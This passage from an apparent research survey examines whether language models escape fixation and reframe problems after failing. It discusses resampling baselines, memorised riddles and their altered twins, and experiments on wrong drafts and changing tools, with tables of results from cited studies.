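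This can be avoided by estimating the baseline for each problem from fresh attempts at that problem, computing pass@k for each, and then averaging the results. Repeated runs also make it possible to see whether the problems differ in success rate. Two fresh attempts at the same problem would both succeed 0.16% of the time if every problem had p = 4%, but 0.32% of the time in the mixture of impossible problems and problems with p = 8%.

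Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, applies this idea to curves that plot an agent's success against the time a task takes a person. Zhao proves that these curves can't establish that an agent's risk of failure changes within a task, because tasks with constant but different risks can produce the same kind of curve. Some analysts had read the curves as evidence that the risk falls as an agent gets further into a task. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations, but only under certain assumptions, including that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be in a short one. In Zhao's experiments, asking for twice as many steps made models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared.

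### What success rates leave open

Even with a correct baseline for each problem, comparing success rates doesn't show which frames a solver used. In the two-frame example, suppose a solver has a 4% chance of leaving the wrong frame after each failure and keeps the productive frame once it has it. This solver is slightly fixated by definition, since 4% is below the fresh-attempt rate of 5%. But its success rate exactly matches that of fresh attempts, for any number of attempts, because keeping the productive frame after an unlucky failure makes up for finding it more slowly.

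Success above the baseline is just as ambiguous. Suppose a solver stays in one frame, starts with a 4% chance of success, and gains one percentage point after each failure because the error messages help it correct details. It succeeds within twenty attempts about 95% of the time, as does the solver that reframes.

A model may also guess a correct answer without a good frame or good execution. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 640 random guesses would include the right one about 47% of the time. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models that many attempts at AIME problems and acknowledge that a correct answer can come without valid reasoning. They inspected a sample of outputs by hand and found valid reasoning behind most of the correct answers, so guessing was probably not the main source of success.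 Guessing matters more on the hardest problems, where a single lucky hit counts as a solution.

A tester can look beyond the final score for a frame change before the answer. If the tester records in advance which actions belong to which frame, even failed attempts provide evidence. The tester can then make the comparison in the definitions, between how often attempts after a failure use the productive frame and how often fresh attempts do. In the example, the solver that improves within one frame would show no change, and the slightly fixated solver would enter the productive frame less often than fresh attempts do but never leave it.

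Hints about the frame can help separate failure to adopt the productive frame from failure to solve the problem within it. A first-attempt accuracy of 4% can come from adopting the productive frame 5% of the time and succeeding within it 80% of the time, or from adopting it 40% of the time and succeeding 10% of the time. Fresh attempts reach 56% in both cases. If a hint supplies the productive frame, the success rate should rise to about 80% in the first case and 10% in the second.

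In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) estimated how often a fresh attempt finds a strategy, using 57 olympiad problems and four models. They treat success as two steps, discovering a strategy and executing it. To measure execution, they gave each model a sketch of a working proof in at most 25 words. To measure overall success, they ran 24 fresh attempts per problem without the sketch, each with a budget of 200,000 tokens. They then divided the success rate without the sketch by the success rate with it. For example, rates of 4% without the sketch and 80% with it would mean that an estimated 5% of fresh attempts find a strategy.

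With the sketch, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs within the first 200,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within the same limit and 153 with eight times as many tokens, so it often had a usable strategy but needed more time to turn it into a proof. Overall, continuing an unfinished Opus run did somewhat better than the resampling baseline of starting again. This may be because Opus was finishing proofs already on the right track, without reframing the problem.

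Hasan and colleagues' main model assumes that a run is equally likely to discover a strategy in each new block of 200,000 tokens, however long it has gone without one. This rules out both fixation and reframing. For GPT-5.5, which executed almost every strategy quickly, a forecast from fresh attempts alone missed the results of long runs by only two or three solved proofs out of 171. So the earlier work in these runs seems to have had little overall effect on the search for a strategy, although opposite effects on different problems could have cancelled out. Results for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 fitted better if discovery became less likely later in a run, as it would with fixation. But 38 of its 171 runs ended early with a wrong proof in which the model had found no gap. The models had to criticise their own proofs, and no grader told them when they had failed, so the experiment is a poor guide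 to how they would respond to a known failure.

A hint can also show whether failed attempts make the model better at using the productive frame. If the hint works equally well with and without failed attempts in the context, they haven't, and any advantage of the retries most likely comes from finding that frame more often.

Transfer tests, as in the matchstick experiments, check whether the solver keeps what it found. In the example, a solver that kept the new frame would succeed on its first attempt at another problem of the same kind up to 80% of the time, compared with 4% for one that didn't. In an early use of transfer, a thesis on how people learn which feature of an object determines its category, Trabasso used new problems to check which feature learners had adopted, and predicted the results from how the original learning had gone. Seven of eight predictions were accurate. However,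 transfer doesn't show that failure prompted the new frame, because a solver can also keep and reuse a frame it found by chance.

### Is reframing only sampling over frames?

A sceptic could object that there is no real difference between reframing and a lucky extra attempt, because a language model samples everything it writes, including any text that moves it to a new frame. The solver that leaves the wrong frame with probability 0.15 also depends on chance, so reframing would be resampling at a higher level.

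Reframing differs from a lucky extra attempt in that failure changes the odds of adopting the productive frame. A solver that starts afresh each time might have a 5% chance of adopting that frame, however many attempts have failed. If the chance rises to 15% after a failure, the failure has affected which frame the solver tries next, even though that frame is still drawn at random.

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In 1962 Frank Restle proposed that someone learning a category picks a hypothesis at random and, after an error, draws again from the full set, including the hypothesis that just failed. This is pure resampling over frames, and it was testable because it implied that earlier errors don't affect which hypothesis the learner draws next. Later experiments produced evidence against it.

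A harder case lies between the two. Suppose a problem has twenty equally likely frames, only one of them productive, and an attempt in the productive frame always succeeds. A solver that crosses off each frame as it fails has a 5% chance of success on its first attempt, 5.3% after one failure and 10% after ten. Because failure changes the odds, this counts as reframing under the working definition, even though the solver only has to keep a list of failed frames. Anyone who reserves the word for insight will find this too broad. But a list can help a great deal when one wrong frame dominates. In the candle problem, ruling out "attach the candle directly to the wall" removes most of what people try, so they become much more likely to try using the box.

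The distinction also matters more in practice as the productive frame becomes rarer. If a fresh attempt adopted that frame once in 10,000 times instead of once in 20, twenty fresh attempts would solve the problem about 0.2% of the time. A solver that still moved to the frame with probability 0.15 after each failure would solve the problem about 95% of the time, as before.

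## Do models fall back on the solutions of familiar puzzles?

The resampling baseline can't show whether a model worked out an answer or had seen it before. *Contamination* is the presence of test problems, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It can bias the result of a reframing test in either direction.

A model that remembers the solution to the candle problem, which is to empty the box and pin it to the wall as a shelf, can look insightful without ever having been stuck. If the tester changes the problem so that the wall already has a shelf, the candle can simply stand on it, and a model that still empties the box and pins it up looks fixated. The same memory produces both results, so a tester who used only one version would find the model flexible or rigid depending on which version it was.

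### Thirty riddles with the trick taken out

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people on 30 riddles from the internet and on altered versions of them, with a few words changed in each so that a plain reading gives the answer. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, the day after he arrived. Another riddle asks what has keys but can't open locks (a piano). The altered version asks what has keys and *can* open locks (a locksmith, for example).

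Nine models each answered all 60 questions ten times, starting afresh each time. The prompt asked for one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model graded the answers and agreed closely with a human grader on a sample of 240. In a parallel experiment, 100 adults at Princeton University each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit.

The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. The models looked for a trick in about half of their answers to altered riddles, compared with 12% for people. Of the models' errors on those riddles, 90.8% involved a trick that wasn't there. The table also shows how many of the original riddles each model could complete almost word for word.

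| Solver | Riddles completed from memory | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
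| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | – | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The completion figures come from a test for memorisation. Each model received the first 40% of every original riddle and had to continue it word for word, which is hard without having seen the text. All nine models could finish a well-known riddle about an echo, but there were other riddles that none of them could finish.

The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered version. If the chance of success started at 50%, it would become about 59% and 43%, respectively. This is a correlation, but the difficulty of the riddles can't easily explain it, because an easier riddle should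 have improved results on both versions.

However, a model can know the famous answer to a riddle and still notice that it doesn't fit an altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same share of riddles, but Gemini got 86% of the altered ones right and Opus got 35%.

The comparison with people is fairer on the altered riddles than on the real ones. Fascendini and colleagues dropped eight answers from participants who already knew the riddle, but they could not do the same for the models. So the models' lead on the real riddles is poor evidence that models are more inventive than people.

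Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per question, but they found that some questions had other valid answers and counted those too in their main results. For example, a valid answer to the altered cowboy riddle is that the horse's name is Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday. Under the original rule, people scored 36.7% and 77.4%, and the models still did much worse on the altered riddles, so the main finding holds under both rules. Because the looser rule accepts other valid answers, the models mostly lost points for answers that contradict the question, such as "a piano" for something that opens locks.

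Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models failed to check whether the question called for a trick, even if it was reasonable to expect one because most questions worded like riddles contain one. This criticism seems right when the wording rules out the trick answer. Expecting a trick explains why a model would think of a piano first, but not why it would give that as its final answer.

The study recorded only first answers and never told a model that it was wrong and should try again. The results therefore measure how often a fresh attempt starts in the wrong frame, but not how hard that frame is to leave. They also concern habits from training, not mental sets induced by examples in the prompt. A follow-up could tell the model that its answer was wrong and test whether its next answer is better than a fresh attempt, using the ten fresh answers to each riddle as a resampling baseline.

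### Results with extended reasoning on

Fascendini and colleagues report that extended reasoning was off for all nine models, so none of them wrote a long reasoning trace before answering. This is an important limit because a trace could help a model notice that the cowboy left on a Monday, but it could also lead the model back to the famous version of the puzzle.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of the second effect. The researchers wrote 164 altered problems, 84 based on mathematics benchmarks and 80 on ten kinds of logic puzzle. One is based on the puzzle that introduced the Fibonacci numbers, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, decided the rabbits must be infertile only temporarily,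 and calculated the usual growth.

Four of the models could run with extended reasoning off or on. The table shows the average share of correct answers over 16 attempts per problem, first with reasoning off and then with it on. AIME and MATH500 are the two mathematics benchmarks that Jang and colleagues adapted.

| Model | Altered puzzles | Altered AIME problems | Altered MATH500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
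| Qwen3-32B | 68% → 37% | 43% → 30% | 47% → 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% → 38% | 43% → 21% | 54% → 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% → 53% | 51% → 47% | 36% → 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% → 66% | 52% → 46% | 50% → 48% |

The mathematics results are less reliable because some of the answer keys are wrong. Jang and colleagues print six of the altered mathematics problems, and three are faulty. One asks for the solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the key lists 3 and −1, although −1 makes the denominator zero. Another key gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. The third problem asks for the least value of a sum, but no least value exists because one of the numbers only has to be greater than 1. A model that reasons correctly about such problems would be marked wrong.

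The sample puzzles have simpler answers, so the puzzle column is better evidence. Three of the four models did much worse in that column with reasoning turned on, and the fourth was unaffected.

Reducing reasoning does not always help. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on the altered AIME problems but fell from 73% to 29% on the original ones. OpenAI's o4-mini did better with more reasoning on the altered MATH500 problems, improving from 27% at its lowest reasoning setting to 39% at its highest.

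*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable view of reasoning. It tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, solved 59.7% of them, and GPT-4o, which doesn't, solved 29.5%. There were 48 puzzles that only o3 solved and three that only GPT-4o solved. But the two models were trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. The leading models were also close to perfect on the original puzzles, so even o3 did much worse when the wording changed.

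Later models show signs of the same problem. *TuringSpace* (2026) examines models that reason at length while solving interactive puzzles based on CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs. The models switched to the correct belief about a puzzle in only 6.5% of attempts, and almost always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. They often relied on an idea of how such puzzles usually work, even though nothing on the screen supported it.

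Some of these models found the right answer and then rejected it. In one puzzle, a model calculated where a falling block would land, stated the result, and then submitted the cell it had picked at the start because it was unsure how far the block would fall. A tester who only looks for the correct idea in the trace would count this as a reframing, although the model never acted on that idea.

These studies don't show that extended reasoning generally fixes or causes the problem. The effect differs between models, and only Jang and colleagues compared the same model with reasoning on and off.

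### Medical questions that invite the usual response

Familiar patterns can also mislead in professional work. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions in which the usual medical response is wrong. In one, a patient who takes blood thinners has become less alert, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain and call for a head scan. But the patient has anencephaly, which in this question means having no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. The right choice is to gather more information.

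Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer it. Five other physicians then took the test and averaged 66%. The four best models, including two that reason at length, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 48% and 52%. DeepSeek-R1 scored only two percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. In one answer, o1 recommended rechecking a patient's blood pressure on the forehead, which is impossible.

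Newer models do better. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested reasoning models at their highest setting on the same questions. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, and neither it nor three other models differed significantly from the physicians. But there were only five physicians, so the human average could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 75%. The five best models also reliably gave the right answer to 55% to 70% of the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed, which suggests that the models don't simply share the physicians' blind spots.

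Contamination could explain part of the improvement. Kim and colleagues had put the questions online, so later models may have trained on them. Neither study can rule this out by comparing each question with a fresh variant.

The questions also lack ordinary versions for comparison, such as one in which the same patient has a brain, so a tester can't tell whether a model chose the scan because of the familiar pattern, because it misread the question, or because it didn't know what anencephaly is. Kim and colleagues tried to limit errors from missing knowledge by requiring only basic knowledge, but they acknowledge that they haven't formally confirmed that the questions measure the Einstellung effect.

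An older dataset includes a control of this kind, although its scores are now only of historical interest. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) uses puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Contestants sort 16 clues into four related groups of four, and the show's writers choose clues that seem to belong to more than one group. The contestants solved 285 of 494 puzzles, while GPT-4 solved seven at best.

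To see how much of the difficulty came from the misleading clues, Alavi Naeini and colleagues randomly swapped groups between puzzles, which broke up most of the planned false trails but kept the groups intact. GPT-4 then solved up to 68. It solved up to 471 in another version with no false trails, but that version also replaced the show's obscure references with simple word categories, so the random swap is the better comparison. Its result suggests that false trails held GPT-4 back, but that other difficulties, such as not knowing the references, mattered more.

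### Altered twins, generated puzzles and private items

The most direct way to check whether a model answers from the question or from memory is to test it on an altered version of a familiar puzzle. A tester only has to change a few words, and scores can drop sharply. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports a gap of about 60% between scores on simple Chinese school problems and scores on versions with one crucial condition changed, across 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images.

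A wrong answer to a twin can still have several causes. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses altered versions of puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. Some of the models' answers contradicted the altered examples. The models may have reproduced a memorized solution, or they may have applied patterns from widely spoken languages. One proposed way to find out is to write new puzzles, which have no published solutions, in extinct languages.

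Paraphrasing the puzzle adds a second check. As *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains, a model that relies on memory should keep its answer when a small edit changes the meaning, and may lose it when new wording leaves the meaning the same. A model that works the problem out should change its answer only when the meaning changes. However, a famous puzzle is easy to recognise in other words, so a correct answer to a paraphrase doesn't rule out memory.

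Most of the twins described here also have a drawback as tests of reframing, because they make the puzzle easier by removing the need for a trick. They show whether a model can drop a familiar answer, but not whether it can find an unfamiliar one. A more demanding twin would block the old trick and require another. For example, if the cowboy riddle added that the horse's name is Thunder, the solver would need a different explanation, such as the cowboy arriving just after midnight on Sunday and leaving later that day.

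A computer can generate enough puzzles for testing. *MathSticks* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2025) contains 1.4 million false matchstick equations, with digits like those on a calculator display, that can be corrected in one or two moves. The generator tried the legal moves on each equation and kept the ones that made it true, so every puzzle has a solution and a program can check any answer. The same method would have prevented the errors in the answer keys for the altered mathematics problems.

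Ji and colleagues released 400 of the puzzles as a test set. Three adults averaged 92% on it, while GPT-4o solved none. The best model in 2025, o3, solved 60% when the prompt included the equation as text and 38.5% when it included only the picture, so misreading the sticks caused many of its failures.

A generator produces new puzzles, but they still rely on the same type of trick. Some of the puzzles require changing a plus to a minus or the reverse, and a solver who knows that signs can change can use this in all of them. Training a model on the 1.4 million published puzzles would resemble Luchins's training on a huge scale. The model could become very good at new puzzles while applying a single practised method. An agent that can run code could also solve the puzzles without reframing anything, by trying every legal move as the generator did.

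A tester can instead write new puzzles, keep them private and replace them after use. Less familiar material also helps, such as the Japanese children's riddles in the NazoNazo benchmark. Private items are the best protection against remembered answers, but they have costs of their own:

- Testing a model over the internet sends the puzzles to the company that runs it, so they are strictly private only until their first use.
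- Outsiders can't check the answer keys. Readers can find the errors in Jang and colleagues' samples only because the problems are in print.
- A new set may be easier or harder than the last. To compare scores over time, the tester has to run at least one older model on both sets.
- Puzzle writers borrow from one another, and a new story can hide a well-known trick.

Alavi Naeini and colleagues took a lighter precaution. Their quiz puzzles were already on fan websites, so they released the dataset as a compressed file to make it less likely to end up in training text. They also argued that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the solutions because its scores were low. That argument doesn't apply to a model that scores well, and that is the case where testers most need to know whether it has seen the solutions.

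Inventing new kinds of trick is the only one of these methods that deals with the main difficulty, and no program can yet do it reliably. Until one can, a completion test on the original puzzles is a useful addition to any of the other methods, since it identifies the puzzles a model has memorized best. It can miss puzzles whose solution the model has learned but whose wording it hasn't memorized.

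### Fixation or a guess that the user made a mistake?

Someone who asks a near-copy of a famous riddle may have misremembered it. Suppose 90% of such near-copies are mistakes. A model that always answers the famous version would then give users what they want 90% of the time, but it would score zero on a test containing only deliberately changed riddles. Its answers would look like fixation even if it had detected the change and reasonably treated it as probably a mistake.

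Jang and colleagues saw this in the reasoning traces and call it "input distrust". Models suggested that a problem contained a typo or a bad translation, then solved the familiar version. In one case the prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and the model treated "not" as a typo.

Telling the model that the wording is deliberate should separate the two explanations, because it should help a model that took the altered wording for a mistake but not one that is fixated on the familiar solution. Jang and colleagues tried three versions of such a message with Qwen3-32B. Its accuracy rose from 30% to between 36% and 43% on the altered AIME problems, and from 31% to between 32% and 41% on the altered MATH500 problems. With the best message, its AIME accuracy was close to its score with reasoning off.

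Jang and colleagues conclude that the rigidity persists, and the remaining errors are consistent with that. But the improvement suggests that some of the original errors were guesses about the user. How many errors were of each kind is uncertain, because the margins of error are six to eight percentage points and the faulty answer keys limit the highest possible score.

A tester can also ask the model to restate the problem before solving it. If the restatement leaves out the change, the model probably overlooked it. If the model mentions the change and explains that it will answer the usual version, it has openly guessed that the usual version was intended, and a fair grader would record that separately from an ordinary error. If it restates the change correctly but still gives the famous answer without such an explanation, fixation is the more likely cause.

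Agents allow a cleaner test, because the tester can put the altered fact where the agent will observe it directly, not in a prompt that a user could have mistyped. In a simulated version of the water jar problem, for instance, the agent could fill each jar and read off the amount. If it measures new sizes but still plans its moves for the sizes in the training problems, it can't be doing so because it suspects a typing error.

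Another test is how the model responds when the tester rejects the famous answer. If it gave that answer because it assumed the wording was a mistake, the rejection is good evidence that the wording was intended, and the model should turn to the plain reading more often than it would on a fresh attempt. A fixated model would repeat the answer or look for another trick.

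## Do earlier examples and failed attempts keep a model on the wrong approach?

Altered riddles test habits that a model learned in training. Luchins created a habit during the experiment by having people solve a series of water jar problems with the same formula. An experiment on a language model has to create the habit in the model's context, through earlier problems that an approach solved or earlier attempts that failed.

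### Practice on the long method

The experiment in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) is the closest copy of Luchins's design. It used 12 equations with a missing number, adapted from an experiment on people. In a "complex" equation such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, the solver has to add up the left side and subtract 3. In a "shortcut" equation such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the same method works, but the solver can also cancel the 7s and just add 5 + 9.

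Haq and colleagues gave three models the six shortcut equations either alone or after the six complex ones. They recorded whether the final answer was right and how many steps the model took to reach it. The table shows how many shortcut equations each model got right.

| Model | Answer only, alone | Answer only, after complex equations | Step by step, alone | Step by step, after complex equations |
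|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the models solved a shortcut equation, they took one step if they gave only an answer and three if they reasoned step by step, whether or not they had first practiced on the complex equations. A mental set should have made them take more steps after the practice. Accuracy mostly rose or stayed the same after the practice.

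Haq and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models have mental sets, because the models took more steps than people need when asked to reason step by step. That doesn't follow, since the extra steps came from that request, not from the earlier equations.

Three of the 12 printed answers are also wrong. For 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, the printed answer is 15, but the right one is 19. A model that solved every equation correctly would match the printed answers on only four shortcut equations and five complex ones, and no model scored higher than that. GPT-4o reached both scores when it reasoned step by step, so it may have made no mistakes. The study also has no extinction problem, which is one that the practised method can't solve, so it can't show whether practice would have stopped a model from finding a solution.

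### When the practised tool stops working

An experiment with agents is closer to an extinction problem. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents meeting-scheduling tasks and three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then continued each run from the same point in three ways, for 25 more turns. In one continuation group B kept working, in another group A worked again, and in the third group C worked for the first time. The agents were not told when the working group changed, but calls to a group that wasn't working returned a failure message.

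The table gives the share of those 25 turns in which the agent never called the working group, averaged over 16 runs per model.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6% | 25% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 13% |

An agent that tried one group per turn would fail on at most two of the 25 turns (8%) before finding the working group. GPT-5.5 came close to that rate, but mostly by calling several groups in the same turn. In the third continuation, it called all three in about half of its turns. The other three models missed the working group far more often than an agent trying one group per turn would.

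Not all of those misses show attachment to group B. Gemini missed the working group in 19% of turns even when nothing had changed, and some DeepSeek runs had never settled on the right group. Agents that had tried group C earlier had seen it fail, so they had some reason to avoid it.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Ye measures accuracy by taking the share of calls that go to the working group after each change and multiplying those shares together. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 improved from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models barely changed. GPT-5.5's low starting score reflects its hedging, since it still completed most of its tasks. Because the instruction tells the models when to switch, the improvement shows that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek can follow this policy, not that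 they would arrive at it themselves.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports a similar result from a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning. Every model except DeepSeek did better overall than people, but most of those models' errors came from staying with an old rule, while most human errors had other causes.

### A wrong draft in the context

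The evidence on failed attempts is stronger. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that reason at length on eight tasks. Four were sets of competition mathematics problems, and the others were science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU-Redux), questions about short programs (CRUXEval-I) and an arithmetic puzzle (Game of 24). To save money, they tested the three proprietary models only on the mathematics.

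Cheng and colleagues first had the open-weight models answer every problem with nothing else in the context. They picked the three best models for each task and kept the problems on which those three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. They used the wrong answers as drafts. Each model answered each problem 16 times from a clean context, with one wrong draft, and with two. When they included drafts, they asked the model to check each one step by step, judge it correct or incorrect, and then give a full solution.

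The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models on two of the mathematics sets, AIME24 and HMMT25.

| Model | AIME24, clean | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | HMMT25, clean | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.75 | 98.75 | 95.00 | 99.40 | 99.40 | 98.21 |
| GPT-5 | 88.75 | 88.13 | 86.25 | 91.07 | 84.82 | 85.71 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.75 | 67.50 | 63.13 | 80.36 | 65.48 | 64.58 |
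| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.25 | 43.75 | 43.75 | 61.01 | 48.51 | 49.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.00 | 41.25 | 30.00 | 49.70 | 36.90 | 41.37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.88 | 17.50 | 21.25 | 58.63 | 20.54 | 24.70 |

On AIME24, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, from 51.88% to 17.50%. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than a point, and Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall. Only ten AIME24 problems passed the filter, and GPT-5's drop amounts to one answer in 160. On HMMT25, which had 21 problems, GPT-5's accuracy fell by about six points.

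Gemini may be less robust to wrong drafts than these results suggest. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that were hard for the open-weight models, and Gemini solved nearly all of them from a clean context. A wrong draft might hurt Gemini's performance more on problems that are hard for it.

This experiment compares attempts at the same problems from a clean context and after a failure, so it avoids the mistake of using an average success rate as the baseline. Even with five tries at each AIME24 problem, GPT-OSS-20B still solved 40% with a wrong draft in its context, compared with 83% from a clean context.

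Correct drafts generally raised accuracy by a lot, so the damage does not come only from having more text to read, though that may contribute. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models reason more briefly and check their work less often when the context contains a long additional input. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of a reasoning trace restored accuracy somewhat, and also removing the additional input restored more.

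The drafts in the main experiment could come from another model, and for GPT-OSS-20B they always did. To test the effect of a model's own work, Cheng and colleagues had it repeatedly revise its previous answer. Its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote over independent answers became more accurate as the number of answers grew.

### How close the next answer stays to the draft

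A wrong draft could lower a model's accuracy just by confusing it, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model stayed with the draft's approach. Cheng and colleagues looked at this directly using the Game of 24. The player must combine four whole numbers from 1 to 13 to make 24, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and each number once.

Any such expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The *tree edit distance* between two expressions is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or replaces one number or operation. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the wrong draft is (1 + 2 × 3) × 4, which makes 28. Changing the first multiplication to an addition gives (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 = 24, a correct answer at a distance of one. The expression (1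 + 3) × (2 + 4) also makes 24, but its tree has a different shape and is several changes away from the draft.

Cheng and colleagues found that models wrote solutions closer to a wrong draft when they had read it than when they started from a clean context. The prompt had allowed the models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but the pattern remained when the researchers removed that permission.

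This evidence is useful because the measure does not depend on whether the new answer is right. As the example shows, staying close to a failed attempt can even be the quickest way to a solution. But the measure tracks how far a model moves within the game, not whether it reframes the problem, since both correct answers above use the same permitted moves and have the same goal.

### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

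A model might do badly after a wrong draft because it mistakes the draft for a correct solution. To test this, Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt to tell the model repeatedly that the draft's answer was incorrect and to warn against copying it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 653 Game of 24 puzzles.

| Model | Clean context | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong |
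|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3 | 41.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3 | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5 | 56.7 | 74.1 |
| Nemotron-7B | 75.4 | 46.0 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5 | 43.4 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 32.9 | 48.9 |

The label did not remove the effect for any of the six models, and their solutions stayed closer to the draft than clean solutions did. But it made a large difference. With the label, GPT-OSS-20B recovered 33 of the 37 points it had lost on this puzzle, which suggests that most of its loss came from trusting the draft. Only the remaining loss looks like fixation, because the model had been told that the approach failed.

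On the mathematics problems, the label helped some models and hurt others. Nemotron-32B came within seven points of its clean score on AIME24. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it on all four mathematics sets. Cheng and colleagues don't explain why. On the general-knowledge questions, most models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with a clean context, perhaps because the questions are multiple-choice and the label rules out one option.

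Cheng and colleagues also looked at runs in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. In those runs, Nemotron-32B solved 93.3% of the AIME24 problems, compared with 83.8% from a clean context, while GPT-OSS-20B solved 28.5%, compared with 51.9%. Selecting runs this way favours those that were already going well, which could explain some of Nemotron-32B's gain but not GPT-OSS-20B's drop.

When given a wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B's score on AIME24 rose from 17.5% to 40.6% after further training on examples that reject a wrong draft and then solve the problem from scratch. This training also made the model worse at using correct drafts. A model that ignored everything in its context would never fixate on a wrong draft, but it would also learn nothing from its earlier attempts.

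### Why reasoning helps with slips but not with plans

An earlier result seems to conflict with this one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received a word and added its number to a running total. To see how past errors affected later ones, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories of equal length with a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that wrote a reasoning trace were not affected.

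Yet all the models in *Contextual Drag* reasoned at length, and most still did worse when shown earlier errors. The difference may come from what those errors contain. In the running total task, the plan is given and each step is a small sum, so a model that redoes the sum does not rely on the earlier mistakes. A failed proof or solution also contains a plan for solving the problem, and a model can check every line of that plan and still base its next attempt on it. If this is right, reasoning keeps a model from repeating small errors but does not keep it from reusing a failed approach, which is the only one of the two problems that matters for reframing.

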